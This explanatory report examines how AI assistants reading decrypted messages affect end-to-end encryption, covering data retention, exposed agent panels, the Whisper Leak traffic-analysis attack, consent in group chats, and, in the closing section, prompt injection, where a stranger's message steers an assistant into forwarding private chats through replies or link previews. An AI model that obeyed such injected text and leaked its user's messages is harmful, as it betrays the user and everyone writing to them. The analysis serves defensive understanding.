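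If Bob pastes the message into an ordinary ChatGPT chat, it becomes part of that chat. OpenAI says it keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days, as Dellinger reports, and Anthropic says its default is the same for private chats with Claude. Both companies may keep some of these chats for longer. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for US adults on its free and cheapest plans. It personalises them by default, using past chats and stored memories if memory is also on. Something Alice told Bob could therefore affect which advertisements he sees. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for advertising.

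Meta can read what a user sends when mentioning Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026). A 2025 Stanford study that Christakis cites found that Meta and five other US developers trained on users' chats by default.

By contrast, the sealed servers that produce WhatsApp's message summaries erase the text after each request. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends this to whole conversations with Meta AI. The chat disappears when the user leaves it, and Meta AI can't refer back to it later. Because Meta cannot read the text, it cannot train on it, and a human can review a message only if the user reports it. Bob can therefore ask about Alice's message in WhatsApp without leaving a lasting copy at Meta, provided he knows which option to choose.

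Apple uses a similar design, called Private Cloud Compute, for requests too demanding for the phone. Apple relies on the hardware to stop its staff from reading these requests, whereas Google relies mainly on written rules about who may look at requests and for how long.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent, keeps its records on the user's computer, so the user decides how long to keep them. If the agent uses a company's AI model, that company also receives the text. Christakis notes that developers who connect to a model this way usually get materially different terms than consumers do. Running the model locally avoids sending the text to that company. Either way, the user is responsible for protecting the stored messages.

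### The exposed Clawdbot panels

OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page where the agent's owner can configure it and look through its records. In early 2026, when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that users had left hundreds of these panels open to anyone on the internet, CyberInsider reports. Some did not require a password.

The panels gave access to full conversation histories from services including WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and Slack. They also contained the digital keys that let the agent into its owner's accounts, and some panels let visitors run commands through the agent. In several cases, the data for linking a new device to a Signal account was stored in readable form. One owner had left this data in a public panel, so a stranger could have linked their own device and read the owner's private messages.

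A common configuration mistake contributed to this. Clawdbot could be set up to trust any connection that appeared to come from its own computer. Some owners placed it behind a reverse proxy, a program that forwards connections from the internet. Those connections then appeared to be local, so Clawdbot accepted them.

The figure of "hundreds" includes reachable panels that still required a login, so it overstates how many people's messages were open to anyone. It also does not show that criminals found the panels before O'Reilly did. But anyone could read what was in the open panels without breaking Signal's encryption or tricking the agent. O'Reilly argues that even a password-protected panel is an attractive target, because it holds someone's message history and account keys in one place.

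### What encrypted traffic reveals

An outsider can also learn about a conversation with an assistant without access to any stored copy. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a user's internet connection can sometimes tell what the user is asking a chatbot about, even though the connection is encrypted. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

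Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time so that the user can start reading straight away. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its rough length, and an observer can also time the gaps between pieces. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar patterns of length and timing.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, used an AI model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 AI models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained software to recognise the replies about money laundering and tested it on versions of the question they had left out of the training data.

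The software's score reflected how many of the target conversations it found and how rarely it raised a false alarm, with 100% as a perfect score. It scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models leaked less, and the software scored about 82% to 84% on them. Amazon's models leaked even less.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. This is their least certain result, because the experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to measure such a low rate of false alarms directly, and real internet traffic is more varied. However, the software improved with more training data, and a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

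The attack does not recover the user's words, and the observer has to choose a topic and train the software on it in advance. The experiment used short, direct questions, not requests to summarise private messages. Still, end-to-end encryption is meant to hide the topic as well as the words. If Bob asks a chatbot about Alice's test result, an observer might learn that he is asking about a particular illness, which the encrypted chat with Alice would not have revealed.

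McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some other companies had declined to do so or had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of filler to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. In a test on one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The drop is modest, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that the filler probably makes the current form of the attack impractical.

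Companies can also send more words at once or mix in fake pieces. Sending at least five words or word fragments together removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though one OpenAI model remained vulnerable. Fake pieces also helped, but they doubled or tripled the data sent. None of these measures stopped the attack completely. A model that runs entirely on Bob's phone avoids the problem because it sends no answer over the network for anyone to measure.

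## Is encryption broken if an assistant reads the message after it is decrypted?

When Bob's phone decrypts Alice's message, as it should, and his AI assistant then sends the text to a company's server, nobody has cracked the encryption. People who say that AI assistants break end-to-end encryption and people who deny it mostly agree about this. They disagree partly because "broken" can mean three different things.

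Saying that encryption is broken can mean three things. It can mean that the cryptography has failed, so someone who has only the ciphertext can learn what the message says. It can mean that the whole system, including the phones and everything running on them, lets someone other than Alice and Bob read the message. Or it can mean that a company told its users something that is no longer true. The system can expose messages even when the cipher is sound, and this breaks no promise if the company described the system accurately.

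### Whittaker's argument

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, is concerned with the security of the whole system. In November 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat* that she thinks consumers and businesses are unprepared for agents' security and privacy risks. The following month, she and Udbhav Tiwari gave a talk for Signal at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. LeVasseur (2026), in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, highlights their point that surveillance features are moving from apps into the operating system and the hardware. The operating system handles messages from every app, not just one.

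Whittaker then applied this to encryption, warning in an interview that encryption alone cannot protect users from AI systems with almost unlimited control of their devices, according to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*. By June 2026 she was calling agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data, according to Constantin's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (2026). When Signal began blocking screenshots by assistants in November, she gave a more specific reason, which SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) summarises as the risk that agents scanning the screen could cause private data to be uploaded to outside servers.

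The argument has four steps:

1. An agent needs sweeping permissions to be useful.
2. Those permissions let it read messages after the messaging app has decrypted them, and the app often cannot refuse.
3. The text can then leave the phone, either because the AI model runs on a company's server or because someone tricks the agent into sending it.
4. End-to-end encryption therefore no longer ensures that only the sender and the recipient can read the message.

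An agent that is supposed to handle any task does need sweeping permissions, but a feature that only summarises unread messages needs much less. Whether an app can refuse access depends on the platform. Reuters' testers got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop but not on an iPhone.

Whether the third step happens depends on the agent's design. If the model runs on the phone and has no way to send anything, the text stays on the phone. Whittaker's argument therefore shows that encryption is not enough by itself when an agent has broad access. Encryption still matters, because without it the messaging company and anyone watching the network could read the messages too.

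"Backdoor" is also a stronger word than necessary here. The 2023 draft definition by Knodel notes that the word usually means an intentional compromise of the encryption. That doesn't describe an agent Bob chose to install very well. The word fits better if the phone's maker switches the assistant on without asking him.

### The case that nothing is broken

Formal definitions of end-to-end security generally assume that the devices are safe. *Comments on draft-knodel-e2ee-definition-02* (2021), a discussion on an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, quotes an early attempt at such a definition. Under it, a system is secure if an attacker has a negligible chance of learning the contents of a participant's messages or making the participants end up with different versions of the conversation. The definition excludes attackers who break into a participant's device, because they would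 win "trivially". Eric Rescorla, a co-author of the Messaging Layer Security (MLS) architecture, objected that the definition had problematic edge cases.

By this standard, an assistant that reads messages on Bob's phone is not evidence of how good the encryption is. The same was true of spyware and unencrypted backups before it.

Defenders of assistants can add that Bob is free to share what he receives. If he may show Alice's message to a friend, he may arguably show it to a program too. Freedom of the Press Foundation calls ChatGPT's access to iMessage "a human trust problem" more than a technology problem, since contacts could just as easily take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider. Bob may also find the assistant useful. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, accepts that some people may find it very convenient for an assistant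 to look at their screen and add an event to their calendar.

Whittaker herself has relied on the distinction between the encryption and the people using it. In 2025, a US official using Signal accidentally shared plans for a military attack with a journalist. According to the World Economic Forum's *Privacy is ‘the most valuable right of all’, says Signal’s president* (2025), she afterwards called Signal the "gold standard in private comms". Her description was reasonable because the app had delivered the messages securely to the people in the chat.

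The defenders are right about the cryptography, but their argument from definitions doesn't show that the whole system is secure. Their definition assumes that the devices are safe, and the more often that assumption fails, the less the guarantee protects Alice.

The comparison with sharing works only if Bob decides to share. Knodel and colleagues point out that a friend who shows someone a decoded letter usually does so on purpose, whereas a company can set phones to send copies of messages automatically. The Meta employee whose agent brought up her sister's Signal message did not think she had shared it with anyone. Freedom of the Press Foundation also concedes that AI "amplifies the risk" of an old problem.

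### Who counts as an end?

Both sides say that end-to-end encryption protects messages between the ends, so the answer depends largely on what counts as an end. In *On End-to-End Encryption*, Hale and Komlo (2022) argue that end-to-end encryption is under-defined. They propose that an end-to-end system needs both secure encryption and a property called endness, and they test this combination on systems generally accepted as end-to-end encrypted and on others regarded as failures. They also extend the idea to authentication, which concerns who sent a message.

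Suppose Alice's phone encrypts a message and sends it to a company's server, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to Bob. Even if both connections use an unbreakable cipher, the system isn't end-to-end encrypted between Alice and Bob, because the company can read the message on its server.

The system is end-to-end encrypted if the company counts as one of the ends. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023) defines the ends as a sender and one or more receivers, communicating over a channel that lacks the keys to read the messages or alter them undetected. The ends can be a web browser and a web server. When Bob sends Alice's words to a chatbot over a secure connection, the exchange can therefore be properly encrypted between his phone and the chatbot company, but the problem for Alice is that the company is now a party to it.

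Engineers at the IETF have argued about the same point for webmail, where a company's server handles a user's email. One participant suggested that webmail could be end-to-end encrypted if the server were part of the user's end. If the user outsourced the server to a cloud company, the encryption would in that case still be end-to-end, but with "a very large and insecure endpoint". Another replied that calling this end-to-end encryption was not useful, because the webmail company could read everything.

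If a cloud assistant counts as part of Bob's end, it can read his messages without violating end-to-end encryption, but his end then includes a data centre and the people who run it. Alice would gain little from a guarantee that allowed this.

Knodel and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an endpoint as the user together with the devices the user has authenticated to send and receive messages. They count processing as local only if all of it happens on the user's physical device, and they explicitly exclude a private cloud container, even one that serves a single user. Muse, which gives each user a virtual machine on Meta's servers, would not qualify as local.

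The 2023 draft definition is stricter still, requiring that the application work only for the end user and not for any other entity, even one claiming to have the user's consent. Under this definition, creating an extra identity to give a third party access breaks the encryption, even though the cipher itself is unchanged.

Law enforcement has also pursued this kind of access. Schneier (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, posted the abstract of a law article that identifies five technically distinct ways end-to-end encryption operates in practice. A commenter on the post lists them as true end-to-end encryption, cloud backup, software run as an online service, on-device scanning, and the "ghost" protocol. Under the ghost proposal, the provider would add a hidden participant to a chat. Every copy of the message would be correctly encrypted, but one would go to someone the sender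 doesn't know about.

### When is an AI feature compatible with the encryption?

In a paper published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, Knodel and colleagues distinguish standalone AI features from integrated ones. A standalone feature, such as a search bar in a messaging app that sends questions to a model, is separate from the user's encrypted conversations. An integrated feature processes those conversations, for example to summarise them. The paper is mainly about integrated features because standalone ones do not normally touch encrypted content.

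To judge an integrated feature, they first look at where the model runs. They consider the feature compatible with end-to-end encryption if the model runs entirely on the user's device. If it runs on a server, they consider whether the server handles readable text and, if not, whether cryptography or special hardware protects the text. In their view, sealed server hardware is much better than an ordinary server but offers a different kind of security from encryption, so a company should not describe it as end-to-end encrypted. If anyone trains the model on messages, it also matters who can use the trained model.

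They make four recommendations:

1. **Training:** Nobody should use end-to-end encrypted messages to train a shared model, meaning one that people outside the conversation can use.
2. **Processing:** AI features should run on the user's device where possible. Otherwise, no third party may see or use the messages or anything derived from them, and the messages may serve only to fulfil that user's requests.
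3. **Disclosure:** A messaging company should not claim without qualification to provide end-to-end encryption if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
4. **Consent:** AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on.

The ban on training follows from the strict definition of confidentiality, under which an outsider may not learn any function of a message. A trained model is a function of its training data, and so are its outputs. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model depends on any one item of data, does not solve this. It ensures that adding or removing one item changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. To match end-to-end encryption, ε would have to be zero. The factor would then be one, so the model would learn nothing from Alice's message and training on it would be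 pointless.

The paper also sorts apps into five categories, from strict end-to-end encryption to none. No major app was in the strictest category when Knodel and colleagues wrote, because even Signal has small exceptions such as link previews. They placed Signal and WhatsApp in the second category, which allows such exceptions if users can turn them off. An AI assistant that processes large amounts of text is too big to count as a small exception. Adding an incompatible assistant moves an app into the third category if the assistant is off by default or users can turn it off everywhere, the fourth if they can turn it off only in particular chats, and the fifth if they cannot turn it off.

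This scheme is demanding and in places blunt. WhatsApp's message summaries are optional and run on sealed hardware, but WhatsApp would fall in the same category if they ran on an ordinary server. The categories also work better for features that a messaging company adds to its own app than for assistants that come from elsewhere. If another company's agent could lower Signal's category, Signal would be marked down for something it did not build.

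### Four ways of using an assistant

The practical effect of an assistant depends on which guarantees still hold. Alice may want to keep her message secret from the company that carries it, keep it secret from everyone else outside the chat, or know that Bob wrote the replies she receives.

| What Bob's assistant does | Is the message secret from the messaging company? | Is it secret from others outside the chat? | Can Alice be sure who wrote a message? |
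|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot receives one message that Bob pastes | Yes, unless that company also runs the chatbot | Not from the chatbot company | Yes |
| A model on the phone summarises a chat | Yes | Yes, if the summary stays on the phone | Yes, but the summary may misreport it |
| A cloud assistant reads every notification | Yes, unless that company also runs the assistant | Not from the assistant's company | Yes, if the assistant only reads |
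| An agent replies as Bob | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs and what it sends | Only that the reply came from Bob's device or account |

When Bob pastes one of Alice's messages into a chatbot, he chooses both the message and the chatbot, so this is close to showing it to a friend. The rest of the chat remains secret. The definitions in Knodel and colleagues' paper are less clear here than they first appear. A company that runs a cloud assistant is not a third party to a question the user asks it directly, but it is a third party to Alice's message, which she sent only to Bob. The chatbot may be a standalone feature, but the text Bob pasted into it came from an encrypted chat.

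Summarising the message on the phone keeps it secret from both the messaging company and outsiders. The app can still verify where each original message came from, but not whether the summary is accurate, so Bob should check the chat before acting on anything the summary attributes to Alice.

The claim that the system no longer keeps messages between sender and recipient is strongest when Bob's assistant reads every notification. The assistant's company then receives messages from everyone who writes to Bob, without him choosing each one to share. If a company other than Signal runs the assistant, Signal's servers still receive only ciphertext, so the encryption still works. But if Meta's own agent reads WhatsApp notifications and sends them to Meta's servers, Meta receives text that WhatsApp's encryption is supposed to hide from it.

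Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, concludes that nobody can guarantee the privacy of chats that AI assistants read. This is right for an assistant like this one, but the conclusion is too broad because it also covers models that run entirely on the phone.

When an assistant replies as Bob, Alice's phone accepts the reply as genuine because it comes from Bob's device or account. This matters little if Bob read and approved the reply, but otherwise Alice may rely on something he never said.

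An agent's actions can also reveal the contents of messages to outsiders, even if its AI model is perfectly private. In *The future of Siri, or: why private inference isn’t private enough*, Green (2026) imagines an agent arranging a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to find out when the guests are free and learns that one of them, Mike, has an allergy. To find a restaurant, it might send a more powerful outside model a list of thirty facts about the guests. The same messages could reveal that Mike is having an affair, and the user would have to hope that the agent leaves this out.

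Green thinks systems such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute probably prevent the company running the model from reading the data. But once the agent can contact anyone else, privacy depends on "your assistant's discretion and judgement". A reader replied that Apple's agents reportedly have no access to the public internet. That would prevent leaks by that route, but an agent that can send messages could still reveal private information in one.

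### What were users promised?

A company can keep its encryption intact and still mislead people about it. In November 2024, WhatsApp showed people opening their first chat with Meta AI a notice that "personal messages are never sent to Meta" and remain end-to-end encrypted, but that Meta might use "your AI messages" to improve its AI. Knodel and colleagues object that many users would consider a message to Meta AI personal. They recommend telling users plainly that the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, that Meta receives it, and that they should not include sensitive information.

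The promise is harder to assess when one company makes the messaging app and another makes the assistant. If Signal promises that it cannot read its users' messages, that stays true when Muse reads them on Bob's phone. But users may have understood "end-to-end encrypted" to mean more. The 2023 draft definition lists users' expectations, including that no third party's endpoint can access a conversation for any reason, even if it operates under the user's own identity. A cloud assistant that reads Bob's notifications does not meet that expectation.

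In such cases, the company that makes the assistant is better placed to explain what happens to the messages. Knodel and colleagues recommend that Apple prominently state when its AI features stop an app, including one made by another company, from providing end-to-end encryption. They say people who have turned Apple Intelligence off should know this too. Apple Intelligence was off by default when it came out in October 2024, as they recommend, but by iOS 18.3 Apple had turned it on by default.

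## What can you do if the other person uses an assistant?

Alice can turn off every AI feature on her own phone, but Bob's phone still holds a readable copy of each message she sends him, and only Bob's settings control which assistants can read it. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that an agent on the recipient's device can read a message and "the sender has no way to know it". One exception is when someone mentions Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat, because everyone in the chat can see the mention.

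Signal's screenshot block has the same limit. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), which introduced the block on Windows, explains that the setting affects only the user's own computer. Alice's messages are therefore protected on Bob's computer only if the block is on in his copy of Signal. It usually is, because Signal turns it on by default wherever it offers it. But Bob can switch it off to take screenshots, and *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) warns that doing so may expose his contacts' messages as well as his own.

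### The odds in a group chat

Reuter gives the example of an encrypted family chat that stops being private when Uncle Dieter has his AI assistant summarise it. Only one member has to do this, so the risk grows with the size of the group.

Suppose Alice is in a group of ten, and each of the other nine people has a reading assistant switched on with probability p. If they choose independently, the chance that none of them has one is (1 − p)^9. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^9, which is about 37% if p is 5% and about 87% if p is 20%. The same formula works for other group sizes:

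| Other people in the chat | p = 5% | p = 7% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | 25% | 59% |
| 9 | 37% | 48% | 87% |
| 49 | 92% | 97% | Over 99% |

The 5% and 20% are only illustrations. The 7% comes from a February 2026 YouGov survey of 2,442 US adults and is the share who said they had used a messaging app's built-in AI to summarise chats in the past month. Two-thirds had not used any built-in AI in a messaging app during that time.

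The survey figure could be too high for Alice's group, since someone who summarised one chat did not necessarily summarise hers. It could also be too low, because YouGov asked only about features inside messaging apps, seven months before Apple released Siri AI and Meta released Muse. EMARKETER reports a CNET survey in which 13% of people said they used AI on their phones to summarise or write text. EMARKETER also reports that only 10% of Siri users use it every day, but an assistant with permission to read notifications can receive messages even on days when its owner doesn't open it.

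People may also not know when their phones are using AI. In a survey commissioned by Samsung, which sells phones with AI features, nine in ten Americans used AI on their phones but only 38% realised it, according to Scripps News' *Survey reveals hidden ways AI runs daily phone features*. This suggests that asking people whether they use AI is an unreliable way to find out. However, the survey counted features like weather alerts and autocorrect, so it does not show that most people have an assistant reading their chats.

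The formula also assumes that people choose independently, which is unrealistic because friends and relatives tend to have similar habits. In the YouGov survey, 78% of baby boomers and older people had not used AI in a messaging app in the past month, compared with 67% of all adults. Language also affects which assistant features people can use. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), Siri AI did not support Chinese as of 29 November, and Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English.

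Shared habits can change the result a lot. Suppose that in half of all ten-person groups each member has a 40% chance of using a reading assistant, and in the other half nobody uses one. The average is still 20%, but the share of groups in which at least one of Alice's nine correspondents has an assistant falls from 87% to about 49%. If Alice's friends are keen on AI, though, the chance in her group is about 99%. She can therefore judge the chance better from what she knows about her friends than from a national average.

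### Is this different from a friend who shares a message?

Alice has to trust Bob's discretion whether he uses an assistant or takes screenshots. The two are most alike when Bob pastes a single message into a chatbot. Knodel and colleagues say this may break a social norm but does not break the messaging company's promise. They object more to assistants built into messaging apps, because these make sharing routine and the app's maker encourages people to use them.

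An assistant differs from a friend who gossips partly in how much text it passes on. The friend repeats only the few things he remembers or finds interesting, but if many people let the same assistant read their notifications, one company can end up with messages from millions of conversations.

Bob would also probably hesitate before forwarding Alice's test result to a colleague, which protects her. If an assistant has standing permission to read his messages, it can read the result without Bob stopping to consider whether to share it.

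Alice may never find out about a leak, whether it came from a gossiping friend or from Bob's assistant. But a friend who passes on a secret knows that he did it, and Alice can ask him. Bob may not know what his assistant has read. The Meta employee, for example, didn't know that Muse had read a Signal message until it reminded her about it.

A leak by a person is often more harmful than one through an assistant because it is deliberate. An angry ex-partner can pick the most damaging message and send it to Alice's employer, while an assistant's maker usually has no interest in Alice personally. A screenshot is probably still the bigger danger if she mainly fears someone she knows, but assistants add more to her risk if she is worried about companies, hackers or governments that could search many people's messages at once.

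Social norms also help limit what friends share. Knodel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information violates privacy depends on the context. For example, a private psychiatrist who told a school about a child's ADHD diagnosis would seriously violate the child's privacy, but people might expect a psychiatrist employed by the school to tell the child's teacher. Most people know whether a friend would mind them forwarding a message, but they have had much less time to work out whether the friend would mind an AI summary.

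### What Advanced Chat Privacy blocks

Unlike most privacy settings, WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy applies to everyone in a chat, so if Alice turns it on, it also takes effect in Bob's app. According to WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025), the setting stops people from exporting the chat, automatically downloading photos and videos to their phones, and using messages for AI features. The company recommends it for sensitive groups whose members may not all know each other well, such as health support groups.

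The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes more cautiously in *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) that the setting disables "some" Meta AI features. EFF also corrects a viral post that falsely claimed Meta's AI could read people's private chats unless they turned the setting on.

The setting is off by default, and people have to turn it on separately for each chat. Anyone in the chat can turn it off, unless a group administrator has stopped ordinary members from editing the group's settings. In a one-to-one chat, Alice can't stop Bob from turning it off. If he does, WhatsApp shows a notice in the chat, so she can stop writing.

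The setting also leaves many ways to copy messages. EFF notes that people can still take screenshots. Neither EFF nor WhatsApp lists other companies' assistants among the things the setting blocks, and those assistants don't need WhatsApp's export button or Meta AI to read the messages.

WhatsApp therefore overstates what the setting does when it suggests people can trust that nobody can take their words outside the chat. The setting helps when group members want to protect each other but might otherwise leak something by accident. It does little against someone who is determined to copy the messages or has forgotten that another assistant is reading them. WhatsApp called this the first version and said it planned to add more protections.

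### Should the chat show that an assistant is reading?

A messaging app could show a notice whenever someone uses AI on a conversation. WhatsApp could easily do this for its own summaries, since its app sends the messages to be summarised, but it chose not to let others in the chat see when someone has used the feature. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) presents this as a privacy benefit.

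WhatsApp has a point, because Bob may not want his friends to know that he skipped 200 of their messages. But Alice can't object to a summary she doesn't know about. As a compromise, WhatsApp could show a notice that the chat allows AI summaries, without naming anyone who has asked for one.

The app often can't detect assistants that run outside it, so its notices would be much less reliable for those assistants. If Alice got used to seeing notices, she might take their absence as proof that nobody was using an assistant.

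A messaging app that told everyone in the chat when a program was reading its window could also reveal private information about Bob. Screen readers and AI agents can look alike to the app, so the alert could reveal that he has a disability.

### Asking everyone for consent

One option is to ask everyone in the chat for permission before an assistant reads it. Knodel and colleagues say designers of AI features need to consider group consent. They note that one person generally can't consent for another, and compare shared messages to genetic data, which reveals information about a whole family. Some scholars of "group privacy" argue that when information is about a group, even permission from every member is not enough.

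*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how one of its authors added a personal AI agent called Liv to group chats, sometimes after asking each person and sometimes without asking. Even people who agreed often did not understand what they were agreeing to. They were used to chatbots whose memory, if any, belongs to the person talking to them, and did not realise that agreeing to Liv's presence was different from agreeing to how it would process their messages. One person tested whether Liv would leak gossip and used its refusal to decide how far to trust it. The test was sensible, but it could not show where Liv's data was stored or who else could read it.

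In another example from the study, three people in a group of five each bring their own agent. Each agent would need permission from the four people who don't own it, which makes 12 permissions. If all ten members of a larger group had agents, the total would be 90. People would have to decide again when someone joined the group or an agent gained new abilities, and many would probably start clicking "agree" without reading.

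Unanimous consent would also be hard to get. If each of the nine other people in Bob's group independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only about 39% of the time. Letting one person block the assistant may be right for a support group. In a group arranging a football match, it could stop everyone else from using a harmless feature, and some members would probably use an outside assistant without asking.

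In theory, the assistant could detect on its own that a message concerns other people. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for situations where information that one person holds also reveals something about others. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models identify everyone affected when someone is about to share such information, and whether they detect that consent is missing. A model that did this well might warn Bob before sending Alice's news to someone else. It could not ask Alice's permission before reading her message, because it has to read it to know what it is about.

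### A request that Alice cannot enforce

A messaging app could mark a chat as off-limits to assistants, so Alice wouldn't have to ask Bob each time. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers do something similar for a whole app, covering the screen, files and notifications. This could help Alice more than any setting on her own phone, because it would apply on Bob's phone without any action from him. Marking individual chats would be more flexible than covering the whole app, since Bob could still use an assistant in his football group.

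Either kind of signal works only if the software on Bob's phone follows it, and Alice's app can't check that. Her app could query Bob's app about whether assistants are blocked, but a modified app could return a false answer, and even an unmodified one might not be able to detect whether they are.

Phone makers could try to solve this with hardware that verifies which software a device is running. Alice's app might then refuse to send messages to a phone that allowed assistants. But this would give Alice, or the companies that wrote the rules, some control over what Bob can run on his own phone. It also wouldn't stop him from photographing the screen with another phone and giving the picture to a chatbot.

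### What Alice can do now

The most useful thing Alice can do is talk to Bob. She could ask specifically whether any assistant can read his notifications or screen, and whether he has linked an agent to his account. If he has an iPhone, he can exclude a messaging app from Siri AI using a setting that Apple added in iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the setting in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Alice can't check that Bob has excluded the app, but he may be glad to help if he simply hadn't thought about the problem.

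She can also choose an app that blocks assistants by default on both her device and Bob's. On WhatsApp, she can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy and, in a group, ask an administrator to lock the setting.

Disappearing messages help against assistants that Bob installs later. If he gives ChatGPT access to his stored iMessages next year, it could find anything Alice has sent him that is still on his Mac. It can't find messages that the app has already deleted, unless another copy exists.

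Alice can send her most sensitive messages to fewer people. If p is 5%, telling one friend instead of a group of nine lowers the chance that a recipient has a reading assistant from 37% to 5%, and she only has to ask one person about their settings.

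## How can an incoming message turn an assistant against its user?

In most cases so far, an assistant exposed messages because of how its maker designed it or how its user set it up. An attacker can also cause a leak by sending Bob a message. When Bob's assistant reads it, the AI model may treat the text as an instruction and, for example, forward Alice's messages to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

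### Why a model can mistake a message for an instruction

A language model receives everything in its context window as one stream of text. When Bob asks for a summary of his unread messages, that stream contains the developer's instructions, his request and the messages, and any of them can affect the output.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. If a website pastes what a visitor types straight into a database command, the database may run the visitor's text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

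David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can mark which text is data and train a model to give its instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. These measures make attacks harder but don't create a firm boundary, because the model still processes the markings, the instructions and the data in the same way.

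David C suggests thinking of a model as a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Bob's assistant is allowed to read his chats, so a stranger who isn't tries to use the assistant to read them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

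In the prompt injection attacks described here, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have used the assistant. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

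### What encryption does about it

Mallory, the eavesdropper in the first section, can't read Alice's messages to Bob because they are encrypted, but can still write to Bob. The messaging app will encrypt Mallory's message, deliver it unaltered and correctly show that it came from Mallory's account. If Bob's assistant reads all his new messages together, Mallory's text will be in the same context window as Alice's.

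Encryption doesn't check whether a message is safe for a language model to read, so a user may be harmed when her assistant reads a message from a stranger that she never saw herself.

End-to-end encryption also prevents the messaging company from filtering out such messages. An email provider can scan incoming mail and quarantine anything suspicious, but Signal's servers handle only ciphertext, so a filter has to run on Bob's phone or at the company that runs his assistant. The messaging company can still use metadata, for example to spot an account that suddenly writes to thousands of strangers, but metadata won't expose a single such message sent to one person.

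Weaker encryption would not solve the problem. Filters look for patterns, and David C warns that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways to evade a list of banned phrases. In the best-known email case, described below, Microsoft could read the email and had a filter designed to detect prompt injection, but the attack still got through.

Refusing messages from strangers protects Bob only partly, because Mallory could be a member of one of his groups or could have taken over the account of someone he knows.

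### The three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an AI agent if the agent combines three things:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can influence
3. a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can use a message to steal Bob's private data only if Bob's assistant can read that data, reads messages from strangers, and can send data out. An assistant that reads only Bob's private notes never sees an attacker's text. One that reads strangers' messages but can't open anything private has nothing private to leak. If an assistant can read both but can't send anything out, the data stays where it is.

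An agent that manages someone's messages meets all three conditions, often through a single app. The chat history is private data, anyone who can message the user can supply untrusted content, and an agent that can answer messages can send text to other people.

Replies are the most obvious way for data to leak, but pictures and link previews that load automatically can also carry information to an outside server. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes this weakness in software Anthropic had published to connect AI models to the workplace chat service Slack. Even an agent that posted only in a private channel could leak data to a third party, because Slack fetched the link preview. Anthropic no longer maintains the software. Calls to other tools an agent may have, such as web search or a calendar, can also carry data.

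Companies usually respond to a reported attack by blocking the route the data took. Willison lists fourteen AI products found to have this kind of weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, and writes that the companies promptly fixed almost all of the weaknesses. Such fixes work less well when users combine tools from different makers, because each tool may be reasonable on its own and no single company is responsible for the combination.

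The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to deceive Bob or get his agent to do something harmful doesn't need the agent to send data anywhere. If a malicious message makes the agent misreport what Alice wrote in a summary, Bob could act on the false summary even though no data has left his phone.

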